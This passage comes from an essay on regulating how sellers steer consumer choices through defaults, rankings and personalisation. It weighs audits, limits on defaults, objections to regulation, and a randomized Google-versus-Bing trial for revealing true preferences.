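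*Audits* can measure exposure without anyone first deciding how much is too much. Researchers have done this from outside with browser extensions, and Amazon reportedly favoured its own products less as regulators took an interest. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits and give approved researchers access to some data. To detect distorted learning, auditors would also need the platform to run a months-long ranking experiment like the one described earlier.

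*Limits on defaults* restrict the seller directly, but what replaces the default matters more than the limit, as the Bing simulations showed. Users benefit most when a limit comes with a trial and a prompt to choose.

### Reasons to leave sellers alone

A rule against steering would cost money even where nobody steers. In Zeyveld's simulations, the supermarket couldn't raise its later profit by choosing what shoppers learned about, so a law on grocery substitutions would make every shop prove it wasn't steering when it had no reason to. Google pays billions for defaults, which supporters of regulation can cite as evidence that exposure is valuable to a seller. But the payments don't show how much of that value comes from users' false beliefs, because a third of people never reconsider a default whatever they believe. The case for regulation is stronger in search, where one firm controls most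 people's starting point, than in a supermarket, where customers can choose another product on their next visit.

Rules could also take away personalisation that benefits people. In the supermarket simulation, using customer data to raise immediate profit helped ice cream shoppers but hurt those buying apple sauce. Regulators could try to forbid only the use of buyers' predicted mistakes, which Heidhues and colleagues distinguish from the use of their true tastes. Both uses raise sales, so a regulator would need to see what the firm's own tests measure. A firm can tell the two apart only if it tracks more than purchases, such as returns and later satisfaction.

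The hardest objection to answer is that regulators can't see people's true preferences. If Apple's customers seem content with Google, an official who decides they would prefer something else may be wrong. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars to the D.C. Circuit* stresses courts' institutional limits and the unequal harms from their errors. Berkeley Policy Institute's *Amicus Brief to D.C. Circuit Court in United States v. Google* describes another brief, which argues that nobody can reliably predict a market's outcomes from its structure and recommends evidence such as field experiments.

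A regulator doesn't need to know what people prefer if it can arrange for them to find out. It could pay one randomly chosen group to use Google for a month and then Bing, pay another to use them in the opposite order, and have everyone choose at the end. If the two groups chose alike, the regulator could be fairly confident that people were choosing from experience rather than keeping what they had used last. If each group favoured the search engine it had used last, habit would be shaping the choice, and a trial followed by a choice screen would mostly help whichever firm went last.
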